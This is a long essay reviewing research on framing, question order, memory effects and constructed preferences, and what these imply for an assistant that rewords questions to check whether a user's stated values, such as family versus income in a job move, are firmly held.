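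Reflection did not reduce the effects of order and wording either. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and "different ways of describing the case". They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants, but the effects were the same size.

One objection is that the two versions of the disease problem do not mean the same thing. David Mandel argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme better than the stated number suggests. "600 people will die" would then mean "at least 600", and the gamble would be the sensible choice. But participants also read a second scenario with the opposite wording, and their answers to it moved towards those the first wording had produced. If the two wordings carried different information, the order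 in which participants read them should not have mattered so much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman add that experts who know the original experiment would probably understand the numbers as exact.

It is less clear whether general principles are steadier than verdicts on particular cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. Among the philosophers, 59 per cent supported it after reading the trolley cases in one order and 62 per cent after reading them in the other. In an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order had changed support by 16 percentage points. In the later study, 32 per cent of philosophers who had read about the trapdoor said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about the push. What the assistant has been discussing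 could just as easily influence a user's general belief that family comes first.

### How often does wording change a moral judgment?

The disease problem produces unusually large effects, so it is a poor guide to moral questions in general. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a description in terms of good outcomes, such as lives saved, with an equivalent description in terms of bad ones.

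When different people read the two versions, the average gap was 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with small effects seemed to be missing from the literature, which suggests that researchers or journals had left disappointing results unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues included estimates of the missing results, the gap fell to 0.22. Roughly, this means that if half of people approved of an action in one wording, about 59 per cent would approve of it in the other, compared with about 69 per cent using the uncorrected gap. The effect was similar whether or not lives were at stake.

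Joanna Demaree-Cotton thinks that shifts of this kind leave most moral judgments intact. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014), she replied to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who later worked on the meta-analysis with McDonald. He had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Demaree-Cotton pointed out that an effect can be real and still change few people's minds. Reliability depends on how likely someone is to have judged differently if only the wording or order had changed.

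Demaree-Cotton estimated the share of people whose moral judgments would change with the order of the cases by subtracting one group's figure from the other's. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, people read about a man who lies about a defect in a car he is selling. When they read about a lie to a stranger before a lie to a friend, 88 per cent judged the lie to the friend to be worse. In the reverse order, 66 per cent did. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton inferred that 78 per cent of people would have given the same judgment in either order. Across all the significant effects in the literature that Demaree-Cotton surveyed, this share averaged about 80 per cent and ranged from 60 to 96 per cent.

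McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups cannot show how many individuals would change their judgment. By the formula given earlier for split ballots, the share of people who would judge the car seller differently in the two orders could be anywhere from 22 to 46 per cent. Demaree-Cotton's figure of 78 per cent is correct only if everyone who switched would do so in the same direction, so it is an upper limit on consistency rather than an estimate.

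The two sides also drew on different experiments. Most of Demaree-Cotton's studies varied the order of the cases, and a few changed the person in the story from "Jim" to "you". Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because it asks which programme people would choose, not which is morally right. McDonald and colleagues included it, and most of their data came from variations on it. Their results suggest that including it matters somewhat, since the original problem had a larger effect than the other scenarios taken together.

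Neither collection has much to do with decisions like the job move. McDonald and colleagues excluded judgments people make about their own lives, such as whether to have an operation. Demaree-Cotton expected framing to have less effect on everyday matters that people have strong opinions about, and cited a review in which strong attitudes and personal involvement reduced the effect. But Demaree-Cotton acknowledged that nobody had confirmed this for moral judgments, and Krosnick and Schuman's experiments are a reason to doubt that strong opinions reduce framing effects.

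In *Reliable but not home free?* (2016), James Andow accepts for the sake of argument that most verdicts stay the same, but replies that wording can still change how strongly people hold them. He cites a study by Liao and colleagues in which people rated their agreement, from 1 to 6, that it was permissible to divert a trolley. The average was 3.10 after one earlier case and 3.82 after another. Such shifts matter because people weigh considerations against each other. Andow discusses Philip Stratton-Lake's suggestion that practically everyone agrees that killing a person counts against an action, even if they disagree about whether it is decisive. A user may likewise consistently believe that both family and income matter, while the balance between them, which is what the assistant is asking about, changes with the phrasing.

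Andow's argument also suggests how a wording check might partly work even if rewording can shift any view. Suppose a new wording moves everyone one point towards income on a six-point scale, where 6 is the family end. A user at 6 moves to 5 and still says "family", while a user at 4 moves to 3 and now says "income". On a yes-or-no question, an answer that stays the same after rewording could therefore indicate a lopsided preference.

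However, a lopsided preference may be new. A user who has believed for twenty years that family should count slightly more than income starts near the middle and could easily fail the check, while a user whose father fell ill yesterday may start at the far end and pass. This may also help explain why certainty protected so few people from the effects of rewording in Krosnick and Schuman's surveys, since people can be very certain of a moderate view.

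### Both framings, and no reframing at all

Only 19 of the 109 articles in McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis contributed experiments in which each person judged both versions. These experiments also showed a clear effect on average, but its size can't be compared with the effect size in the split-ballot experiments because researchers calculate it differently.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect by showing the same participants both framings. They concluded that the results strengthened the evidence that some moral judgments, though not all, are unreliable. Because each participant saw both versions, a change in judgment is hard to dismiss as a difference between two groups of people, and it may have occurred despite an effort to look consistent.

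The form in which people respond can matter as much as the description of the case. *Moral preference reversals* (*Cognition*, 2024) reports five studies on this and finds that people's moral judgments can reverse completely when the task changes, even when the same people do both tasks. The article concludes that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments in the moment, much as they do consumer preferences. If a user's answer to an open question differs from their choice between two options, the change in task may therefore be the cause, rather than the change in wording.

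However, people also change their moral judgments when the wording stays almost the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart, and changed only the characters' names. On each dilemma, between about 10 and 20 per cent of people moved from one side of the scale to the other, including 10 per cent on pushing someone off a footbridge and 20 per cent on a dilemma about gas. Around half changed their rating to some degree.

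Some of those people may have had a good reason to change their minds. Either way, an assistant that asks a reworded question a week later will see some reversals that the rewording didn't cause. Such changes tend to cancel out across the large groups in a split ballot, but they don't for a single user.

### What a firm view protects against

The first premise is false as a claim about everyone with an earlier commitment. The table on speeches against democracy implies that, if the two halves of the sample were alike, between 17 and 46 per cent of the very certain people would have given inconsistent answers to the two questions. So at most about five in six would have passed a wording check that used those two verbs.

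For people who found the issue difficult, the range is 19 to 68 per cent. The two ranges overlap so much that the uncertain people could have been far less consistent than the certain ones, or no less consistent. Krosnick and Schuman's experiments show that a new wording does not generally push people with weak views further in one direction than people with strong views. They do not show whether people with weak views switch more often in both directions.

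There is some reason to think strongly held views and moral judgments withstand rewording, since strong attitudes last longer than weak ones. But if a wording check separates firm views from weak ones because firm views last longer, the rewording may add nothing, and the assistant could learn as much by asking the same question again a few weeks later.

The premise that strongly held views withstand rewording is best supported when the rewording adds a middle option. In all three of Krosnick and Schuman's experiments, people with strong views were much less likely to choose that option. If an assistant asked a user to choose between family and income, then later asked again with "about equally" as a third option, sticking with "family" would be some evidence of a strong preference. Switching to "about equally" would be as ambiguous as any other middle answer.

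The evidence on the influence of earlier questions is mixed. Lavine and colleagues' work suggests that a user with a well-established view might be less affected by an earlier discussion of rent and salary. But an assistant would need to ask several questions about the view to identify such a user, and asking them might change the view.

People with strong views were at least as susceptible as anyone else to changes of verb, agree/disagree statements and added counterarguments. The same appears to be true of descriptions in terms of gains and losses, which an assistant could easily introduce by accident. For example, "Would you give up weekly visits to your parents for a higher salary?" presents the visits as a loss, while "Would you give up a higher salary for weekly visits to your parents?" presents the salary as the loss. Judging by the evidence from philosophers, a user who had made up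 their mind long ago could still answer no to both questions.

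## What happens when the same person is asked in two wordings?

A wording check lacks the main protection of a split ballot, because a user's first answer can affect the second. The user may remember what they said and repeat it without thinking the question through. They may want to look consistent to the assistant or to themselves. Or they may assume that nobody asks for the same information twice, and try to work out what new information the second question is meant to get.

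People who remember their first answer and want to be consistent would give matching answers more often, while people who assume the second question calls for a new answer would do so less often. So asking the same person twice could hide an effect of wording or create the appearance of one.

### How much people remember

Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, tested 115 current and former students in a computer lab in Barcelona. Near the start of a questionnaire, participants rated from 0 to 10 how easy they found it to deal with important problems in their lives. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, they saw the question again, said whether they remembered their answer, and tried to reproduce it. Sixty per cent picked the same number.

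Some participants would have repeated their answer without remembering it, because their view had not changed or because they guessed well. To allow for this, Schwarz and colleagues used a method from a 1990 Dutch study by van Meurs and Saris. Among participants who said they remembered their answer, 66 per cent reproduced it, compared with 49 per cent of those who said they didn't. The difference of 17 percentage points is the estimated effect of memory. It applies only to the two-thirds of participants who said they remembered, so memory would explain the matching answers of about 11 per cent of the whole sample.

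The subtraction assumes that people who remember their answers and people who don't have equally stable views, which may be wrong. Someone with a firm view may find it easier both to remember an answer and to arrive at it again. If so, the method attributes to memory some of the consistency that comes from conviction. Schwarz and colleagues mention a possible error in the other direction, since some participants may have denied remembering to avoid a follow-up question.

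Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023) found much the same in a larger study, *Memory Effects*. They asked 1,858 members of a randomly sampled German panel questions about the environment, then asked them to reproduce their answers about 20 minutes later. Respondents did so 61 per cent of the time on an 11-point scale, and the estimated effect of memory was 20 percentage points. For questions about attitudes, such as how acceptable it would be to pay more for environmentally friendly products, the same calculation gives 27 percentage points.

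People who had chosen either end of the scale reproduced their answer 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 56 per cent for everyone else. This is a problem for a wording check, because the strong answers that an assistant would most like to treat as settled are also the easiest to repeat from memory. Short scales probably make the problem worse. Rettig and colleagues cite a study in which 88 per cent of people reproduced a rating on a five-point scale, and a choice between "family" and "income" has only two options, though having fewer options also makes a correct guess more likely.

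Talking about other things between the two questions may not make people forget their first answer. In the Barcelona study, people who took 29 minutes remembered no worse than people who took 11. Schwarz and colleagues also tried to interfere with memory by having half the participants spend a minute judging whether sentences containing fragments of the original question were grammatical. But 75 per cent of these participants said they remembered their answer, compared with 58 per cent of the others, perhaps because the fragments reminded them of it. In contrast, Van Meurs and Saris had found that memory effects disappeared after 24 minutes of questions on similar topics but only after 80 minutes of questions on other topics. It is hard to say which result would apply to a user who spends the interval discussing the same job offer.

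All three studies asked people to reproduce their earlier answer, not to answer the question again. They show that many people could repeat themselves from memory, but not how many would do so if simply asked again. Rettig and colleagues say that this needs more research, but they point to a related practice in which interviewers show people their previous answer and ask whether anything has changed. People in such interviews report too little change, apparently because agreeing with the old answer is easier than rethinking it. Chat users can usually see their previous answer too, because it is still on the screen.

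### Whether people stick to their first answer

Political scientists have a more direct test of whether people stick to their first answer. They run the same experiment in two forms, one in which people answer once and one in which they answer twice. If people do stick to their first answer, new wording or information should have less effect on those who have already answered.

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared asking people once with asking them twice in six studies. Asking twice tended to give the same results, and its estimates were much more precise because it compared each person's two answers. Many researchers took this as a justification for asking twice.

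Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 13,163 American adults. Every participant took part in six experiments, two in the single-answer form and four in the repeated form. In three of the experiments, people answered a question, read some information or an argument, and answered again. The other three changed the question itself. One of these asked about government spending on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor", the pair of labels that produced such large differences in the General Social Survey. Jordan and colleagues ran everything in three separate samples and scored support from 0 to 1:

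| Sample | Extra support for "assistance to the poor", one wording per person | Extra support, both wordings to each person | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmeriSpeak (recruited at random) | 0.202 | 0.159 | −21% |
| Prolific (volunteers) | 0.165 | 0.110 | −33% |
| Lucid (volunteers) | 0.169 | 0.135 | −20% |

The gap shrank in every sample, but most of it remained. People who had answered about "welfare" a few minutes earlier still gave noticeably more support to "assistance to the poor". So a second wording can reveal a response effect even when the person has already seen the first. Studies that showed people both framings of a moral dilemma also suggest this.

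Across all six experiments and three samples, asking twice shrank effects by 20 per cent on average (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5 per cent). This could happen if one person in five repeated their first answer, because those people would show no difference between the wordings and the average difference would fall by a fifth. Other patterns could produce the same figure, such as everybody adjusting their second answer slightly.

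The evidence is weaker for the three experiments that changed the question. Taken alone, they showed a shrinkage of 14.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.153). Much of the uncertainty comes from Prolific participants' answers about a methadone clinic either a quarter of a mile or two miles from their home, where asking about both distances made the difference 76.5 per cent larger. Without that result the shrinkage would be 22.7 per cent and significant, but disagreeing with the other results is not a good reason to exclude it. The clinic experiment is also a poor model for a wording check because the two distances describe different proposals. The third experiment also compared different policies, affirmative action for women and for racial minorities. Only the welfare experiment comes close to rewording the same question.

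Jordan and colleagues also varied how many other items came between the two questions. Many researchers put the questions as far apart as possible so that people will forget the first, but the distance hardly mattered. If anything, each extra item shrank the effect slightly more, by a little over 1 per cent of its average size. This small trend may have another cause, because people with long gaps had also answered other repeated questions along the way.

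Many people did not notice that their answers had changed. In the three experiments that repeated a question after giving people information or an argument, 30 per cent of second answers differed from the first. Jordan and colleagues then asked whether people's support had changed since earlier in the survey. Half of those whose answers had changed said their support was about the same, and another 11 per cent reported a change in the wrong direction. So if an assistant received two conflicting answers and asked "Have you changed your mind?", the user might sincerely say no.

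This also limits how much the wish to be consistent can affect people's answers, because they can't deliberately repeat an answer they have forgotten. Effects shrank by 54 per cent among people who correctly described their change, or lack of change, and by only 2 per cent among the rest, as expected if consistency depends on memory. But the information people read also made them more likely to misjudge their change, so sorting them by accuracy could have produced this pattern by itself. Jordan and colleagues call the result suggestive.

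*New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, the later version of the paper, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2026, reports "consistent attenuation" and still recommends asking twice in many cases. That advice makes sense for a researcher who wants a precise average and can accept one that is somewhat too small. It makes less sense for an assistant, which would misread the people who repeat themselves.

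### When a second question sounds like a request for something new

In ordinary conversation, people rarely ask for something they have just been told. If a friend asks how you are and then how you are feeling about everything, you will probably assume the second question is about something else. The survey respondents who had just rated their marriage and then seemed to leave it out of their general happiness may have reasoned the same way.

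McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, contrast two hypotheses about asking for people's opinions both before and after they read an argument. Under the "opinion anchor" hypothesis, people stick to the opinion they first stated because they want to be consistent, which makes arguments seem less persuasive. Under the "opportunity to revise" hypothesis, asking again invites people to update. They might assume that researchers wouldn't want the same information twice, and so answer the second question as if it were about the argument they had just read.

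Two experiments with about 2,000 Americans each tested both hypotheses. One asked about government negotiation of drug prices. Support was 23 points lower among people who answered only once, after reading that negotiation could limit access to new drugs, than among people who had read no argument. Others answered both before and after reading the argument, and their support fell by 51 points, from 93.5 to 42.2 per cent. In the other experiment, on statehood for Washington, D.C., two arguments also seemed more persuasive when people answered repeatedly, but neither difference reached the usual level of statistical significance.

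McDonald and Hanmer concluded that people had taken the opportunity to revise. Their results point in the opposite direction from those of Jordan and colleagues, who also gave people information between two identical questions. This may be partly because the two teams made different comparisons. Most of Jordan and colleagues' experiments compared people who had all answered twice, so any general tendency to change an answer when asked again would largely cancel out. McDonald and Hanmer compared each person's later answer with their earlier one, and nobody answered twice without reading an argument. Some of their 51 points could therefore come from people who changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

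An assistant would be making the same kind of comparison as McDonald and Hanmer. It would see one user's answer change, without a second user who heard the same wording twice for comparison. It would also ask again within seconds, with nothing in between to explain why. If a user has just said that family should count for more than income and then reads "Should income count for more than being near your family here?", they may suspect that the assistant was dissatisfied with the first answer.

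### The carryover gap

In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) work out how these influences affect an experiment in which everyone answers the same question in two wordings. Their running example is the welfare question from Clifford and colleagues' studies. Half the participants hear "welfare" first and "assistance to the poor" second, and the other half hear the reverse.

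Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the average support for spending on "welfare" at the time of the first and second questions, if no earlier question had any influence. Let *w* be the extra support that comes from saying "assistance to the poor". Finally, let *c*ᵂ be the carryover from having heard "welfare" first, and *c*ᴬ the carryover from having heard "assistance" first. Then the average answers are:

| | First question | Second question |
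|---|---|---|
| "Welfare" first | *b*₁ | *b*₂ + *w* + *c*ᵂ |
| "Assistance" first | *b*₁ + *w* | *b*₂ + *c*ᴬ |

Subtracting "welfare" from "assistance" among the first answers gives *w*, the true wording effect. Doing the same among the second answers gives *w* + *c*ᵂ − *c*ᴬ. Liu and Zhang call the extra part, *c*ᵂ − *c*ᴬ, the carryover gap. If it is *g*, the average of the two comparisons is

*w* + *g*/2.

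Averaging both rounds gives the wording effect plus half the carryover gap. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

The sign of *g* depends on why the first answer matters. If people try to be consistent, those who began with "welfare" will express less support in their second answer than they otherwise would, and those who began with "assistance" will express more. Then *c*ᵂ is negative, *c*ᴬ is positive, and the average understates the wording effect. If people instead think that the second question must be about something different, they will exaggerate the contrast, and the average will overstate the effect. In Jordan and colleagues' AmeriSpeak sample, the extra support fell from 0.202 to 0.159. If the first answers showed the full 0.202, the 0.043 drop is half the gap, and the second answers alone would have differed by only about 0.12.

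The first question can influence the second answer even when the gap is zero. Both orders might raise everyone's second answer by the same amount. Or some people might stick to their first answer while others exaggerate the contrast with it, so that the two effects cancel out. The average would then be correct even though hardly anyone's second answer was what it would have been without the first question. A correct average is enough for a study of public opinion, but not for an assistant asking one user about their values.

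### Why finding no carryover proves little

Researchers often check for carryover by testing whether the wording effect differs between first and second answers. In Clifford and colleagues' welfare experiment, where 453 people answered both wordings on a three-point scale, "assistance" got 0.289 points more support in first answers and 0.268 points more in second answers. The difference of 0.021 was far from significant, which seems to suggest little carryover.

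Liu and Zhang took the same data and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had heard "welfare" first. This cut the wording effect among second answers to about 0.07 and the average effect across the two rounds from 0.278 to about 0.18. The test still found no significant carryover, so a nonsignificant result shouldn't be taken as proof that there was none.

The carryover test is weak because it counts chance differences between the two groups twice. Suppose the people who hear "assistance" first happen to be keener on public spending. Their answers make the wording effect look too large in the first round and, because they are then asked about "welfare", too small in the second. Averaging the rounds cancels these errors, but the carryover test subtracts one round from the other, which adds the errors together. With 453 people, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance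 of detecting a wording effect of 0.20 points. A carryover gap had to reach 0.34 points, more than the whole wording effect, to have the same chance of being detected.

Using the test to decide what to report makes the result less reliable. Some researchers average both rounds if the test finds no carryover gap and otherwise use only the first answers. Liu and Zhang calculated that, in an experiment like this one, the resulting 95 per cent confidence interval would contain the true wording effect 92 per cent of the time if there were no carryover gap, and as little as 43 per cent of the time if the gap were 0.19 points.

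They recommend calculating how large the gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If *t* is the average effect divided by its standard error, the gap must be at least 2(1 − 1.96/|*t*|) times the average effect for the result to stop being significant. In the welfare experiment *t* is 8.5, so the gap would have to be about 1.5 times the effect. Carryover that large is unlikely, so it is safe to say that "welfare" attracts less support, though it is harder to say how much less.

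### Two variants in one chat

Even this kind of reasoning doesn't work with a single user, because there is no second group that heard the variants in the other order. In Liu and Zhang's model, the difference between the user's two answers is the sum of any real change of mind, the effect of the new wording and the carryover from the first question. The assistant can observe the sum but can't separate its parts. If the two answers are the same, the wording may have had no effect, or it may have moved the user towards income while the wish to be consistent moved them back.

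A user says that being near family should count for more than income, then says no when the assistant asks whether income should count for more. The two answers would agree if the user had put family first for years, but they would also agree if the user had decided a minute earlier and could still see the first answer on the screen. Swapping the priorities can detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is asked, but it can't detect when a user is staying consistent with an answer they remember.

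Suppose instead that the user replies, "Well, income matters too." Their first answer may have been shaky. Or, having already answered the question, they may think the assistant now wants to hear the other side and politely provide it. The assistant could make this second possibility less likely by explaining that it is asking again because wording can affect answers. But the explanation would also tell the user that it is checking for consistency, which might make them try harder to be consistent.

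Ten minutes of other conversation between the two wordings would probably make little difference, judging by the results on memory and distance. Waiting a week might help more, but some users would change sides for reasons unrelated to the wording, as happened with Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's moral dilemmas. Waiting also wouldn't undo any lasting change the first question made to the user's view.

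Only the first answer is free of influence from other variants, although the earlier conversation may have affected it. A developer could therefore have the assistant randomly choose which variant each user sees first. The first answers across many users would then form an ordinary split ballot, and comparing them with the second answers would show roughly how large a carryover gap the assistant's chats produce. The developer would need a great many users, because a small study that found no gap would have the same weakness as the welfare experiment.

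## Can the first question create the view that later questions find?

Answering a question can give a user a view they didn't have before. A user who has never compared family with income may read the assistant's question, think of a parent's recent fall, and decide that family comes first. When the assistant asks again with the priorities swapped, the user can apply this new view without remembering the earlier answer or trying to look consistent. The user's answers to every later variant would then reflect a real commitment, but the assistant would mistake it for one the user held before the first question.

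How often this happens depends on whether people tend to have views before anyone asks, and on whether views formed on the spot last.

### Whether there was a view to begin with

The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that most people had views on many political issues. Between 1956 and 1960, researchers interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart, and many of them changed sides. According to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), Converse reasoned that if people had been changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further apart over four years than over two. They didn't, and the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. He concluded that many people had no position and chose an answer almost at random, to oblige the interviewer or hide their ignorance. Researchers call these answers nonattitudes.

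Converse's simplest model divided the public into people with fixed opinions and people who in effect tossed a coin each time. Under this model, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews was tossing a coin, so their second answer should not help predict their third. This was almost exactly true for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and close to true for the other questions. The model also implies that some people with no opinion give the same answer twice by chance. If 80 per cent of people tossed a coin, 60 per cent of the public would still give the same answer twice, and two-thirds of those would have no opinion.

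Christopher Achen, Robert Erikson and others replied that the instability was mostly measurement error. In their view, most people have stable attitudes, but vague questions make it hard to state them precisely, so a person's answers vary around a fixed position. As this explanation predicts, averaging several questions on the same subject makes people's scores more stable. But averaging reduces random variation from any source, including variation in the opinions themselves.

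Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tried to separate the two explanations. If vague questions were to blame, everyone's answers should be about equally unstable. Using an American survey of the same people in 1972 and 1976, they averaged each person's answers to four economic questions and checked whether the person knew which presidential candidate was further to the left on each. The correlation between the two years was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, but 0.36, even after averaging, among those who placed them correctly on none. Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions, and that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

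That supports Converse, but people can give stable answers without having held the view before they were asked. Freeder and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have no opinion on an issue until someone asks, and then answer with the first thing that comes to mind, which is their party's position. Such people could pass a wording check on an issue they had never thought about.

Family and income are also more familiar than economic policy. Even people who did not know where the parties stood had fairly stable views on abortion, which people can form an opinion on without expertise. So outright nonattitudes are probably rarer in the job-move case than in Converse's surveys.

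### Too many reasons rather than none

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both explanations. Like Tourangeau and Rasinski, they thought people answer from a sample of their beliefs, especially those they have thought about recently. They added that most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues, and answer by averaging the reasons on their mind at that moment.

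Suppose four-fifths of a user's considerations favour family, and the user answers from one consideration drawn at random. The user says "family" 80 per cent of the time and gives the same answer twice 68 per cent of the time. If the user instead draws three and goes with the majority, the figures rise to 90 and 81 per cent. A question that begins "On reflection" invites people to think harder, which can make their answers steadier even if they were no more settled beforehand.

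Zaller and Feldman tested their model with a telephone survey of 457 Americans in May 1987, 360 of whom took part again in June. The questions concerned job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half the participants answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. Between 36 and 48 per cent of them showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. The other half discussed the key phrases in each question before answering it, and about 75 per cent of them showed some ambivalence.

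In May, one teacher wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher expressed no doubt in either interview. Zaller and Feldman found that how one-sided people's remarks were within a single interview barely predicted whether they would answer the same way a month later. They suspect that once people see a question in one light, they find it hard to think of the other side. A user might therefore agree with every variant in a ten-minute chat and give only reasons for putting family first, because the opening question brought those reasons to mind.

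In an earlier analysis of the same survey, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) found that people's choices were more stable than their reasons. On job guarantees, among people who explained themselves after answering, the correlation between May and June was 0.69 for their choices and 0.45 for the balance of their remarks. Errors in classifying the remarks could account for some of the difference. One respondent opposed job guarantees both times. In May this person mentioned a duty to help the needy, but in June gave six reasons for leaving people to get ahead on their own and expressed no reservations. The first interview may have settled this person's view, or different considerations may have happened to come to mind in June.

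Zaller later acknowledged that his model explains the views people take from political leaders but overlooks others that are harder to shape. A person's attachment to their parents may well be hard to shape, but the person may never have weighed it against a salary.

### Opinions on laws that don't exist

If researchers invent an issue, they can be sure that nobody had a view on it before they asked. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and a third took a side. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions", according to the University of Cincinnati's *How two academics are trying to break the outrage cycle* (2019). Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports that when the polling firm YouGov repeated the question in Britain, 9 per cent of people wanted to repeal the act and 9 per cent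 wanted to keep it.

The number of people who invent an opinion depends partly on the interviewer. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) ran a split-ballot experiment on three invented issues, then repeated it. They concluded that people answer largely because they feel pressured by how interviewers ask the question and treat "don't know" responses. An assistant could reduce this pressure by telling users they don't need to have a view.

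Many of these invented opinions have reasons behind them. Smith's example is the Monetary Control Bill, the real but obscure proposal about bank regulation. Many people guessed from its name alone that it was an anti-inflation measure. Their answers still reflected a real opinion of inflation, and Smith expects answers of this kind to be fairly consistent over time.

In Britain, Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, similarly found that people worked out what an invented issue was probably about and answered according to their party loyalties and the politics of the day. Those who said they were interested in politics were more likely to offer an opinion, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first. They may have felt that an interested person ought to have a view. In the same way, a user who has just told an assistant how much family means to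 them may feel obliged to rank it above money.

### Arbitrary prices that make sense together

People can also build a consistent set of preferences around an arbitrary starting point. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they named the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy at that price. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet the students' prices still made sense relative to each other, with over 95 per cent valuing the keyboard above a cheaper trackball.

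Ariely and colleagues explain this with two bottles of wine. Suppose a shopper thinks an average bottle is worth between $5 and $30, and a rare one between $10 and $50. The shopper could reasonably answer yes or no if asked whether they would pay $25 for the average bottle. If they happen to say yes, they must also think the rare bottle is worth more than $25. They can now answer further questions about wine consistently, and their taste would look settled to an observer.

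In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant high-pitched tone. Ariely and colleagues asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for tones of different lengths. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents among those who had considered 10. Both groups wanted more money for longer tones, but the gap between them had not noticeably narrowed by the last round.

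A wording check depends on later questions being able to correct a misleading first one. In the most relevant experiment, Ariely and colleagues played 44 people three different noises and suggested a different price for each. Half the people considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half considered the same prices in reverse, so everyone had seen all three by the third noise. The first price had the strongest influence on what people asked for then, even though it had been attached to a different noise. People who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. If the latest price had mattered most, the first group would have asked for more than the second.

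These results come from small groups, and the effect of meaningless numbers has not replicated well. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who repeated the experiment and found "very weak anchoring effects" with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations for suggested numbers in general, but smaller or no effects for random ones. The weak results for social security numbers are only slightly reassuring, because an assistant's question isn't random and a user may reasonably assume that it mentions family because family is relevant.

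An arbitrary price can also change how much people ask to be paid for an experience without changing how they rank it against others. In another of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, people's social security numbers affected how much they wanted to be paid for hearing the tone, but not how annoying they ranked it compared with missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Similarly, a user might have long known that family matters more to them than a nicer office or a grander job title, without knowing how much salary it is worth. If the assistant asked, "Would you give up $10,000 a year to stay near your parents?", the figure could influence every later answer about money without changing that ranking.

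In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues report that people may not know whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. In one study, Ariely offered to read poetry to his students, asking some if they would pay to listen and others if they would listen for pay. Students who had first considered paying then offered money, while the others asked for money, and both groups named larger amounts for longer readings.

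### Defending an answer one never gave

*Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) relates work like Ariely's to the wider question of whether choosing something changes how much a person likes it. Johansson and Hall had already found a way to make people believe they had chosen something they hadn't. In a 2005 experiment, they and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain their choice. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. In the other cases, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

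It also works with moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements. They then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. When asked to explain their positions, 69 per cent of people accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original position.

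The new positions can last. Strandberg and colleagues found this in a similar experiment on political issues (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018). They altered some answers to indicate the opposite position, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When participants rated the same issues later in the session and again a week later, their views had moved towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the altered answer than among those who had only confirmed it. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 produced the same results.

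An honest assistant would not falsify a user's answers, and people who never explained a false answer changed their views less. But the assistant could make a similar mistake innocently. If a user writes "I'd hate to be far from Mum" and the assistant summarises this as "So family comes before income for you", the user may accept the summary. If the assistant then asks why, the user may come up with reasons that make the view last. Asking for reasons may show how deep a commitment goes, but it can also deepen the commitment.

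### Does merely asking change anything?

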